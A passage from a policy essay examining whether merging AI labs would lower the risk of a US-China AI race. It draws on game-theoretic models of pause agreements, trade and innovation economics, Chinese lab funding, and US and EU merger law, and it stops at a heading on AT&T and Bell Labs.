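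Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this reasoning to the United States and China. They think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. Many Americans already think in terms of a race, they argue, citing a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Chinese officials would hardly see such a programme as ordinary industrial policy.

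Forethought also expects that a single American project would probably intensify the race. China might speed up and try harder to steal model weights, and it could centralise its labs faster than the United States. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. But Forethought admits that China may lack the compute to respond, in which case the American lead would grow and the United States would have less reason to race.

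The toy contest gives a rough estimate of how strongly the foreign firm would have to react to cancel the merger's reduction in risk. After a merger with pooled resources, the overall risk returns to 43 per cent if alarm makes the foreign firm raise the share of its effort spent on speed from 43 per cent before the merger to about 62 per cent. The home company would respond by raising its own share from 25 to 29 per cent.

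A rival that simply copied the merger would do less harm. With three equal firms in each country, the risk of disaster is 45 per cent. It falls to 41 per cent if only the home firms merge and pool their resources, and to 33 per cent if the foreign firms do the same. A merger at home alone cuts the home country's chance of winning from 50 to 44 per cent. If the rival copies it, each country's chance is again 50 per cent, and the rival's own firms also stop racing each other.

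The space and missile races show that alarm about a rival can make a state move faster. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American planners believed the United States was far behind and quickly built more missiles. By 1961, when they learned of their mistake, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to give new priority to a delayed American satellite project.

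In both cases the Americans reacted to what they thought the Soviet Union had built, not to how it organised its industry. China might therefore care less about a merger of private companies than about a surprisingly strong American model. A state project openly aimed at beating China would be a clearer signal than a merger. Its effect would still depend on how much China could speed up, because a frightened government can redirect chips and researchers but can't quickly create more of them.

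A rival might also resort to force. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research, but they think the danger would grow if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

### Consolidation and agreements between countries

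A merger could also affect the chances of an agreement to slow down together. Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement in June 2026, but the potential gains are large. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader that pauses alone for 12 months lowers global risk to 29 per cent, and it can't pause for longer without being overtaken. If both countries pause and continue their safety research, they can wait longer, and the risk falls to 27 per cent after 12 months and 7 per cent after 24, provided that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other.

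Each country would be tempted to advance in secret. In the paper's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and a secret advance that the other side fails to answer is worth 3.2. If inspectors discover the advance in time, the race resumes. A country therefore keeps the agreement when the chance $p$ of timely discovery satisfies

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 3.2 \leq 2.5,$$

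which requires a chance of at least 32 per cent.

During a pause, the time available to detect a secret programme shrinks even if nobody cheats. Both countries keep adding chips, so a follower that started a secret programme when the pause began could catch the halted leader in 12 months, but one that started two years later could do so in only 5.7 months. Inspections therefore have to become more frequent, which raises their cost. With illustrative payoffs and costs, after 18.9 months inspections cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of inspection keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

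*Agreements Have a Clock* notes that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them. Supporters of consolidation can extend this point to developers. With one developer in each country, neither government would need to persuade several companies, and no lab could gain by ignoring the agreement while its domestic competitors obeyed it. Inspectors would also have fewer organisations to learn about.

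The paper doesn't support this extension, because its players are governments that already control everything their labs do. A merger also wouldn't necessarily make inspections much cheaper. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, inspectors would count chips, audit data centres and allow training only in audited facilities, and putting the same chips under one owner wouldn't reduce the number to count.

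Having fewer developers could make cheating easier to hide. Forethought points out that competing projects have people with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice. In a single state project, the government responsible for enforcing the agreement at home would also gain the most from breaking it. A foreign government might reasonably place more trust in several private labs that watch one another than in one secretive programme.

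If China pooled three equal labs in response to an American merger, its leading programme's research speed would rise by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, because speed in Gan's model grows with the square root of compute. By the constant-speed formula, the programme could then catch a halted leader in about nine months instead of 12. In the paper's example, an agreement can work only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months, so the two countries could still reach one, but it would break down sooner.

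Some agreements also depend on the size of the lead. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. When the rewards for winning are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the countries is neither too large nor too small. A merger that changed the American lead could therefore make a deal possible or rule it out. A government that owned the discoveries through a single project could offer them directly, whereas one that relied on private labs would first have to persuade or compensate the labs.

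## Whether one firm or several competes better abroad

The number of firms at home may change the size of a country's lead. Economists have long disagreed about whether a country does better in world markets with one large firm or several rivals, and most of their evidence comes from manufacturing. Safety aside, a single firm avoids wasted research and stops home firms from undercutting one another abroad, while several firms have more reason to innovate and are less likely than one firm to miss a good idea.

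### Paying for the same discovery several times

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race for one invention. Each firm pays for its research up front, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. When more firms enter, each spends less, but the invention still arrives sooner. Together the firms spend too much, because each ignores that its success would make its rivals' research worthless.

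Suppose one lab would need 24 months on average to make a discovery and is equally likely to succeed in any month. Two such labs working independently would need 12 months on average, three would need 8 and four would need 6. The fourth lab costs as much as the second but brings the discovery forward by 2 months instead of 12.

*Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) examines research that lowers a firm's own production costs. Because every firm has to pay for much the same improvement, an industry can spend more on research than would be ideal and still have higher production costs than a single well-run programme would achieve.

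Merging AI labs could save a lot of money. Three labs that each spent $4 billion a year on computing for research, roughly what Anthropic spent in 2025, would spend $12 billion in total. If half of each lab's work repeated what the other two were doing, a merged lab would do that half once and save $4 billion. It could spend the savings on a bigger model and assign the best researchers from all three labs to the same problem.

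### Selling to a third country

The other argument for one firm comes from strategic trade theory, which studies how governments can help their firms win profits from foreign rivals. *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer 1985) models one home firm and one foreign firm that both sell to a third country. *International Trade Policy for Oligopolistic Industries* (Dixit 1984) allows for several home firms and several foreign firms.

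In the textbook version, $n$ home firms and $m$ foreign firms sell identical goods, and each decides how much to sell without knowing what the others will do. The price falls by 1 for every extra unit sold. If $A$ is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost of making one unit, each firm sells $A/(n+m+1)$ units and earns the same amount on each. The home firms' combined profit is therefore

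$$\Pi = \frac{nA^2}{(n+m+1)^2}.$$

The table shows the results with one foreign firm and $A = 60$.

| Home firms | Sales per firm | Home profit | Foreign profit | Home share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| 2 | 15 | 450 | 225 | 67% |
| 3 | 12 | 432 | 144 | 75% |
| 4 | 10 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 5 | 8.6 | 367 | 73 | 83% |

Total home profit is highest when the number of home firms, $n$, is one more than the number of foreign firms, $m$, so a country with one foreign rival does best with two firms. The second home firm pushes the price down, which hurts the first, but it also makes the foreign firm sell less. Adding a third lowers home profit, because the extra harm the home firms do to one another outweighs what they take from the foreign firm. Against four foreign firms, the number of Chinese labs that scaling01 tracks, if one home firm would earn 100, three would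 together earn 169 and five would earn 180.

A government can get the same result from one firm by subsidising it. Two home firms sell 30 units between them, and a single firm would also sell 30 if the state paid it 15 per unit. The country again earns 450, net of the subsidy. This is Brander and Spencer's case for export subsidies. By the same reasoning, a country with more than $m+1$ firms should tax exports, because its firms would otherwise sell too much.

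Even small cost savings from a merger can make one firm better than two. If two home firms merge and the cost of making each unit falls from 40 by more than about 1.8, or less than 5 per cent, the merged firm earns more than the two did together. Research spending matters even more. If each home firm must spend more than 50 on development, an eighth of what a lone firm earns, the country is better off with one firm than with two. Anthropic spends more on computing for research than for serving customers, so a frontier lab would almost certainly exceed that threshold.

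The result also depends on how firms compete. *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policy under Oligopoly* (Eaton and Grossman, 1986) shows that the case for a subsidy becomes a case for a tax if firms set prices instead of quantities. When firms set prices and their products differ somewhat, home firms gain by merging, because the merged firm raises its prices, the foreign firm follows, and both earn more. AI labs have features of both models, since they can change their prices overnight but must order chips and data centres long before using them.

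A government may care more about foreign users than about profit. In the table, the home share of sales rises with every firm added, even when the country earns less. Rhodium Group describes such a strategy in China, where cheap models with downloadable weights appeal to countries that have little computing power of their own. If a government wants ministries and factories abroad to run on home-built AI, it may be worth letting home firms undercut each other. Lower prices also benefit customers at home, a gain the export example leaves out.

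### Reasons for rivals to innovate

The export example assumes that the firms' products are fixed. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) compares what a monopolist and a newcomer would gain from inventing a better product. Suppose that a monopolist earns 60 from its current product and that a new one would earn 100. The monopolist gains only 40 by replacing the old product, whereas a newcomer gains 100. If the research costs 50, only the newcomer will do it. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive to innovate the replacement effect.

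Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites AT&T, then the US telephone monopoly, which invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but held them back to protect its business. He acknowledges that monopoly profits helped AT&T pay for its basic research.

A foreign rival weakens the replacement effect. If the monopolist expects a foreign firm to take half of its old business anyway, it has only 30 left to protect, so the new product is worth 70 to it and it funds the research. A national champion with a strong foreign competitor a few months behind therefore has less reason to withhold its inventions than AT&T had. The effect would return if the government kept foreign models out of the home market.

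Several firms can also try different approaches to a hard problem. If each approach has a 30 per cent chance of working, three labs trying unrelated approaches have a 66 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. One large lab could fund the same three approaches, but a single management would have to approve them all. If each management recognises a good idea 60 per cent of the time, three independent managements will all miss it only 6 per cent of the time. They will also fund more bad ideas, so having several firms helps most when the returns from one good idea cover the cost of many failures.

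According to research that Corrigan reviews, large firms spend more on research but get less out of each dollar, and they tend to improve existing products. Small firms more often invent something that makes those products obsolete. This supports having a mix of large and small firms more than it supports any particular number of large ones.

Too much competition can also reduce innovation, because it cuts the profits that pay for research and makes successes easier to copy. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied firms listed in Britain, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how small profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U.

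They argue that innovation first rises with competition because firms that are technologically level innovate to escape their rivals. It later falls, in their account, because firms that are behind have less reason to catch up if they will face fierce competition when they do. Hashmi (2013), in *The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, ran the same analysis on US manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation. He suggests the results differ because British industries had more firms that were technologically level.

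The leading American AI labs are nearly level, so by this theory their rivalry should spur innovation. If they merged, the nearest competitor would be a Chinese lab some months behind. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, a follower copies the leader's previous step whenever the leader takes a new one. The leader can't extend its lead, so it stops innovating until the follower catches up. No real lab would stop completely, but a champion with a safe lead that it can't widen might well innovate less.

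### Evidence from Japanese industry

Porter and Sakakibara (2004) argue in *Competition in Japan* that the Japanese industries that succeeded abroad had fierce rivalry at home, while those in which Japan restricted competition failed abroad. They argue that people were wrong to see Japan's success after the Second World War as evidence for collaboration. Japan's share of world exports rose from 2.9 per cent in 1960 to 9.8 per cent in 1985, while the government allowed cartels, barely enforced competition law and helped to set output in industries such as steel and paper.

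Japanese industry as a whole was no more concentrated than American industry. In a comparison of several hundred industries in each country, using data from 1963, the four largest firms had 35 per cent of the market in the average Japanese industry and 41 per cent in the average American one. Japanese firms also had lower operating margins, at 5.4 per cent in 1985–1989 compared with 10.2 per cent for American firms, whereas high margins would have been a sign of successful collusion.

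*Competing At Home To Win Abroad* (Sakakibara and Porter, 2001) tests statistically whether rivalry at home helps firms compete abroad, using a broad sample of Japanese industries. It measures rivalry by how much firms' market shares shift over time rather than by the number of firms, so two firms that keep taking customers from each other count as stronger rivals than ten whose shares never change. Industries with more rivalry had a larger share of world exports, especially where firms spent heavily on research. Protection from imports was associated with worse export performance.

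This measure matters here because the number of firms alone does not determine how strongly they compete. An industry with three firms could be more competitive than one with six, and a merger of two AI labs would reduce rivalry only if they had been taking customers and ideas from each other. The finding for research-intensive industries is the most relevant to AI, since few other industries spend as large a share of their resources on research.

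But the direction of cause and effect isn't clear. Japan exempted depressed industries from its competition law and allowed cartels during recessions, so some industries may have had cartels because they were failing, rather than failing because they had cartels. Success abroad could also increase rivalry at home, for example if exporters grow large enough to challenge the domestic leader. *Market Share Instability, Concentration, and Trade in Japanese Industries* (2005) reanalyzes Sakakibara and Porter's data, corrects what it describes as empirical problems and concludes that their findings don't hold. It finds that pressure from outside an industry explains domestic rivalry better than the industry's own structure does. If so, a foreign competitor might push firms to compete even in a concentrated industry.

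*Domestic Competitive Position and Export Strategy of Japanese Manufacturing Firms*, which covers 1971 to 1985, finds that firms with medium market shares exported a larger share of their output than either the leaders or the smallest firms in the same industry. Firms that can't win at home may look harder for customers abroad. But the share of output exported measures how much a firm depended on exports, and firms that exported a larger share were not more successful overall.

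Japan also shows that firms can pool some of their research without merging. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara counted members' patents before, during and after a large number of government-sponsored research consortia. The consortia worked best when they did basic research and when the members had a lot to learn from one another. They worked somewhat less well when the members competed for the same customers, as the American AI labs do. A joint programme on the basic science of AI therefore looks more promising than one that builds a product.

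Most studies that compare many industries agree with Sakakibara and Porter that industries with more rivalry at home tend to be more successful abroad. None of these studies covers an industry like frontier AI, in which a handful of firms each spend billions before they have anything to sell. The firms they do cover also usually had years to recover from a mistake.

### Duplication, shared ideas and chips in AI

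Corrigan warned in 2025 that American AI was becoming a "digital monoculture" because a small group of rich companies had concentrated on ever-larger language models. If he is right, merging them would save a lot of duplicated work and lose little variety. But Corrigan concludes that the United States needs more kinds of developer, and he thinks a more varied industry might have produced a low-cost competitor like DeepSeek at home. That is a guess, but it shows why counting labs isn't enough, since three labs that follow the same plan spend three times as much to try one approach.

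How ideas spread between labs matters as much as how many they have. In Gan's model, tripling a lab's chips makes its research only $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ times as fast. Now suppose, again only as an illustration, that three labs stay separate, that a fraction $u$ of each lab's discoveries is new to the other two, and that a fraction $\sigma$ of these new discoveries leaks out to them. Each lab then advances at

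$$1 + 2u\sigma$$

times the speed it would reach alone. If half of the discoveries are new and half of those spread, the figure is 1.5, and a merger would be faster. If 80 per cent are new and 60 per cent of those spread, it is 1.96, and the country does better with three labs.

The answer also depends on why returns diminish. If big labs are slow because large organisations are hard to run, separate labs avoid the problem, although a merged lab could try to avoid it too by giving three independent teams their own chips. If returns diminish because only so many good ideas can be found at any one time, splitting the work among several companies doesn't help, and pooling is at least as fast. Neither $u$ nor $\sigma$ is known for frontier labs. The short gaps between their releases could reflect rapid copying or labs making the same discoveries independently.

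Ideas that spread among American labs also reach China. One channel is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Rhodium Group lists distillation among the ways Chinese labs make up for having fewer chips. A merged American lab could publish less and lose fewer employees to competitors, which would slow the spread of its methods. Merging would not prevent distillation, since anyone who can use a model can collect its answers.

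Pooling chips helps most when no lab has enough. According to Rhodium Group, leaders of Chinese labs have repeatedly described limited access to compute as a core constraint, and smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad solves only part of the problem. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, which had long refused outside investors, changed its mind partly to pay for computing capacity.

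American labs have far more chips than Chinese labs. Rhodium Group thinks electricity supply and transmission are the main constraints on new data centres outside China. A merger wouldn't increase the electricity supply, so it would change who uses the country's computing power but not how much there is. It would still allow the merged firm to train a larger model than any one lab could alone, which is valuable if scale remains the surest way to better AI. DeepSeek's early models raised doubts about that in 2025 by coming surprisingly close to American models at low cost.

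### China's many labs

China has the stronger case for pooling its chips, yet it has kept several labs and put public money into many of them. DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) reports that language-model developers are expanding in the capital with policy support as competition among them intensifies. The state also gives them direction. A 2025 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for AI applications, agents and devices to exceed 70 per cent penetration of the economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though Rhodium Group considers these targets vague.

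The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from China's semiconductor fund. It has never published a list of its investments. 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) used company records and news reports to count about 16 by October 2026, including stakes in DeepSeek, Moonshot and the speech and language company iFlytek. The amounts it could trace came to less than a tenth of the fund. One of the largest was 1.4 billion yuan for Kling, a video-generation business (TechNode, *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment*, 2026). Other public money has gone to the same labs. In July 2026, for example, a social security fund vehicle became a shareholder in Moonshot (鞭牛士, *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面*, 2026).

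The fund's stake in DeepSeek attracted the most attention because it looked like the choice of a national champion. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, calls that reading naive. She compares the Chinese government to the owner of a digital platform because it attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another and makes it hard for them to leave. She argues that the stake is meant to bring DeepSeek's work into line with the rest of the Chinese supply chain. If DeepSeek's popular models run well on Huawei's chips, more developers will buy those chips.

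The fund has since bought the stake, which was only planned when Zhang wrote in June. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) reports that DeepSeek registered the fund as a direct shareholder on 14 July, with 0.28 per cent of the company. 战投观察 puts the price at about 980 million yuan. That was about 2 per cent of the funding round. Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026) reports that the round totalled roughly 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed of his own money.

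State investors supplied about 27 per cent of the 105.5 billion yuan raised in the second round, compared with 2 per cent of the first, according to a report by The Information cited in 杨 (2026), *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported that the new investors, including China Mobile and China Telecom, together hold 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, which the round valued at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). These figures imply that state investors own about 5 per cent of the company. The national AI fund does not appear among the second-round investors, and the new shares would have diluted its stake to about 0.23 per cent.

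Those shares don't give the state much control. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that the second-round investors hold theirs through a partnership managed by a company in which Liang owns 99 per cent. DeepSeek screened the investors, showed them little information and mostly refused to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its rules didn't allow it to invest through such a partnership. The government has stronger ways to influence DeepSeek, such as regulation and its power over which chips Chinese companies may use. Even so, DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partly because Nvidia's advanced chips had become more expensive, so it evidently hasn't given up on foreign hardware.

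Chinese labs are also less independent of each other than their number suggests, because some share investors. Alibaba builds frontier models itself and, according to Zhang, has reportedly invested in Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, partly by giving them credit for its cloud service. Tencent has invested in both Moonshot and DeepSeek (Deng 2026, *Moonshot, DeepSeek and chips*). An investor with shares in two rivals gains little when one takes customers from the other, so shared owners may reduce competition if they have a say in how the labs are run. They can also share ideas and chips among the labs without a merger.

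The Chinese labs' progress shows that a country can get close to the frontier with several developers and a shortage of chips. It doesn't show that one developer would have done worse, because all of them could learn from American models. The competition among them may not last. DeepSeek's two funding rounds raised about 155 billion yuan, more than two and a half times the national AI fund's capital. If investors keep favouring it on that scale, China could end up with one dominant lab without the government having chosen it.

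## Merger law and the national-champion argument

Competition law allows a lab to become a national champion by attracting more money and customers than its rivals, but it restricts buying those rivals. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, bans any acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it and can ask a court to stop a merger before it happens.

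### How a US court would judge a merger of labs

The U.S. Department of Justice and FTC's *Merger Guidelines* (2023) explain how the agencies pick the mergers they challenge. They start with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. When firms with shares $a$ and $b$ merge, the index rises by

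$$(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab.$$

The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30 per cent of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption with other evidence.

In an invented example, five American labs have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the market, so the index is 2,250. Even a merger of the two smallest would add 300 points and trigger the presumption. A merger of the three largest would create a company with 75 per cent of the market and raise the index to 5,950.

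These numbers depend on whether the market includes Chinese models. The usual test is whether a single firm controlling all the American models could profitably raise prices a little, or would lose too many customers to other products. If four Chinese labs have 5 per cent each and the American shares shrink in proportion, the index starts at 1,540. Merging the two smallest American labs then raises it only to 1,732, so the presumption no longer applies. It still applies to a merger of the three largest, which raises the index to 3,908.

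A foreign rival can therefore help merging firms in court if it competes with them for customers, but not because it threatens the nation. In 2004 a court let the American software firm Oracle buy PeopleSoft partly because Germany's SAP belonged in the same market. Meta defeated an FTC monopoly case in 2025 because the judge counted TikTok, then Chinese-owned, among its competitors. But in the Alcoa case of 1945, the court excluded most foreign aluminium from the market because tariffs and shipping costs kept it out of the country. A government that banned Chinese models at home would weaken its champion's best legal defence, which is that it competes with those models for customers.

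The guidelines also cover lost innovation and lost competition for workers. The second could matter a great deal for frontier labs, which bid against one another for a small number of researchers.

The 2023 merger guidelines date from the Biden administration, but Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman under Trump, kept them in effect in a February 2025 memo, calling them largely a restatement of earlier versions and case law. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reports that an FTC lawyer described the guidelines as helpful for AI mergers because the field is volatile.

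### Which benefits count

In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court stopped a merger between the second- and third-largest banks in the Philadelphia area, which would have given the merged bank at least 30 per cent of the local market. The banks argued that a bigger bank could compete with New York for very large loans and would bring business to the city. This was the national-champion argument applied to a city, and the Court rejected it. It held that more competition in one market could not justify less in another, because otherwise every firm in an industry could keep merging until it was as large as the leader. It also held that a merger that lessened competition could not be saved by being beneficial "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits".

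The same reasoning would exclude the safety argument for merging labs. A judge who accepted every number in Gan's model still could not count the lower risk of catastrophe, because that benefit goes to the whole world and the Clayton Act is about competition. Lawyers could present safety as part of product quality, but they would have to show that customers get better quality with fewer labs to choose from.

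An argument based on cost savings has a slightly better chance. Under the guidelines, the companies must show that they can't get the savings without merging, that the savings are verifiable, and that the savings would prevent the loss of competition. Three labs that wanted to stop duplicating research would struggle with the first condition, because they could set up a joint research programme instead.

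A failing firm can sell itself to a competitor if it is likely to collapse, has little hope of reorganising and cannot find a buyer that would harm competition less. A frontier lab that ran out of money might meet the first two conditions but would probably fail the third, since its chips and staff would attract bidders from outside the leading group.

The Clayton Act has no national-security defence. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can recommend that the president block a foreign purchase on security grounds, but it can't authorise a merger that fails the competition test. Officials make security arguments more informally. When the FTC sued the chip designer Qualcomm over its licensing, the departments of defence and energy warned the courts that harsh remedies could let China take the lead in 5G. Qualcomm won its appeal in 2020, and the court's opinion relied on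 ordinary antitrust reasoning without mentioning China.

A president who wanted a national champion could tell the antitrust agencies not to challenge its mergers, without using emergency powers. The DOJ settled its case against Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks in June 2025, shortly before trial, and press reports later described pressure from intelligence officials who wanted a stronger competitor to Huawei. The FTC used to be harder to direct, but Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision has left it as beholden to the White House as the DOJ is. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* predicts that the DOJ will remain open to negotiated settlements under Adam Candeub, whom Trump said in June he would nominate to run its antitrust division.

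Federal inaction wouldn't fully protect the merged lab, because state governments and injured competitors can sue under the same act. A group of states took T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint to trial in 2019 after the DOJ had settled, though they lost. Only Congress could remove the risk, as it did for banks in 1966, three years after the Philadelphia case, with a law that lets a community's needs outweigh the harm to competition. To pass a similar law for AI, legislators would at least have to say openly which benefits they expect and how much competition they would give up for them.

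### Europe's new guidelines

An American merger would probably also need EU approval, because EU merger control applies to any companies with enough sales in Europe. China can also require approval for mergers of firms that sell there. In 2018 Qualcomm gave up a $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP because China never approved it.

The European Commission asks whether a merger would "significantly impede effective competition". If so, the companies can offer remedies, such as selling part of the business, and the Commission can prohibit the merger if these aren't enough. Unlike the American agencies, it doesn't have to go to court first.

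On 7 December 2026 the European Commission adopted new merger guidelines, which apply to mergers notified from the start of 2027. Germany and France had pushed for changes, according to Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026). EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that the guidelines explain when a merger that increases scale may help competition, and that they give more weight to innovation, investment and resilience. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the guidelines would help European companies become "global champions".

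Lawyers who studied the April draft expected a smaller change than this suggests. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) notes that the Commission has long been able to approve a harmful merger because its efficiencies outweigh the harm, but has never done so. The draft invited companies to set out a "theory of benefit" from the start. A&O Shearman's *EU merger control reimagined* calls this the central liberalising change, since benefits and harms would both have to meet the same standard of "more likely than not". But the benefits would still have to reach the customers who would otherwise lose out. The Dutch law firm De Brauw (2026) adds that under the draft, the more market power a merger creates, the less likely its scale is to outweigh the harm. This would count against a national champion, which would have a lot of both scale and market power.

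The guidelines also contain an "innovation shield" for deals involving small innovators and research projects. Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* explains that, in the draft, overlapping firms qualified only if their combined share stayed below 40 per cent and at least three independent firms with comparable research remained. Even if frontier labs counted as small innovators, a merger of three labs out of five would fail the second condition, though a merger of two might pass.

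Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, warned that the reform was no "blank cheque" for monopolies or oligopolies, according to El Español's *Bruselas relaja el control de fusiones para crear 'campeones europeos'* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU eases merger rules to enhance businesses' ability to compete* (2026) reports that the Commission will keep blocking deals that give a few companies too much power at consumers' expense. European law is now more open than American law to arguments about scale and global competition, but probably not open enough to allow a merger of the leading labs.

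### The argument for champions and the replies

In July 2025 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, complained that the US government wanted to lead the world in AI while its antitrust agencies tried to break up the country's leading AI companies. It listed cases against Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple and an investigation of Microsoft. R Street argued that advanced AI needs so much data, computing power and energy that companies often have to be large to develop it. The biggest technology firms had committed $320 billion to AI for 2025. It warned that if these firms lost ground, other countries might adopt Chinese systems with the Chinese government's censorship built in.

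R Street cites Xerox, the American pioneer of photocopying, as a historical warning. A long antitrust case paralysed the company, and Japanese firms took much of its market. American customers got cheaper copiers, but the United States lost its dominance of the industry.

Others go further and want to shield large firms from antitrust and regulation generally, arguing that only these firms have the resources to beat China. R Street would keep antitrust enforcement but asks the agencies to punish specific violations instead of size, and to take global competition into account. Its position is an argument against breaking companies up and gives little support to merging them. Someone could oppose both splitting Google and letting it buy OpenAI, since both positions leave the number of labs unchanged.

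The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, replies that the companies use the race with China to escape oversight. It traces the argument through campaigns against a federal privacy law, an AI accountability bill and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. More recently, it argues, the race has brought the companies subsidies and other state support, and made them look too strategically important to fail. This history is a good reason to check the industry's claims carefully, but it doesn't prove them false, because a company may profit from an argument that is right.

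Corrigan accepts that large firms are better equipped to compete globally and that American leadership in AI would suffer if they declined. But he argues that protection could make them complacent, as he thinks happened to General Motors, Ford and Chrysler before smaller, more efficient Japanese cars arrived in the 1970s. Relying on a few suppliers is also risky. In July 2024, a fault at one security company, CrowdStrike, disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies. A champion's interests can also differ from its country's. Corrigan notes that some prominent American AI firms stayed deeply involved in China and lobbied against US measures to hold back Chinese AI.

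He also cites the defence industry. After the Cold War, the Pentagon encouraged its suppliers to merge, and the number of major aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to five. The Pentagon now worries about its dependence on a few large contractors and has spent heavily on bringing in new suppliers, which suggests that a government can find consolidation much easier to start than to reverse.

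### Train makers in China and Europe

China split its state-owned train maker into two companies, CNR and CSR, in 2000. The two undercut each other to win orders abroad, as the home firms do in the textbook export model. In 2015 the government merged them into CRRC, which became the world's largest train maker.

Siemens and Alstom cited competition from CRRC, China's state-owned train maker, when they proposed to merge their rail businesses in 2017. The European Commission prohibited the merger in February 2019 because it expected higher prices for signalling systems and very high-speed trains, and considered the companies' proposed remedies inadequate. It also found that no Chinese supplier had bid for a European signalling contract or delivered a very high-speed train outside China, and it didn't expect this to change in the foreseeable future. The French and German governments objected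 strongly and proposed letting ministers overrule such decisions.

Both European companies survived. Alstom bought the train business of Canada's Bombardier in 2021, after the Commission approved the deal on the condition that Alstom sell some overlapping product lines. Alstom therefore grew through a merger that left Siemens as a competitor. But in 2023 it ran short of cash, partly because of troubled contracts it had taken over from Bombardier, and the next year it had to raise about €1 billion from shareholders. Siemens' rail business remained profitable, with sales of more than €11 billion in 2024.

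CRRC has had mixed success abroad. It built the high-speed trains that began running in Indonesia in 2023, but still earns roughly nine-tenths of its revenue in China. In 2019 Congress barred American cities from spending federal transit money on CRRC trains. In 2024 CRRC withdrew from a Bulgarian tender after the Commission opened an investigation into its subsidies. Foreign governments distrusted CRRC because the Chinese state backed it, and an AI champion with close ties to Washington might meet similar distrust.

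Prices are hard to compare because orders have different specifications. In Bulgaria, CRRC reportedly bid about half as much as its Spanish competitor Talgo, so the merger doesn't seem to have ended low Chinese bids. Before the merger, in 2014, CNR won a Boston subway contract for $567 million, about half of what Bombardier asked. State support may explain such bids better than the number of Chinese firms. The Boston trains arrived years late, and in 2024 the city's transit authority agreed to pay up to $148 million more. In Europe, rail operators can still ask both Siemens and Alstom for an offer, but we can't observe what a merged company would have charged them.

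The Commission's forecast about Chinese competition has held up fairly well so far, which weakens the claim that Europe needed the merger to survive. AI labs would have a better argument than Siemens and Alstom did, because American and European businesses already use Chinese models. They can download these models in minutes, whereas a foreign train maker needs years of testing and approvals.

### AT&T and Bell Labs

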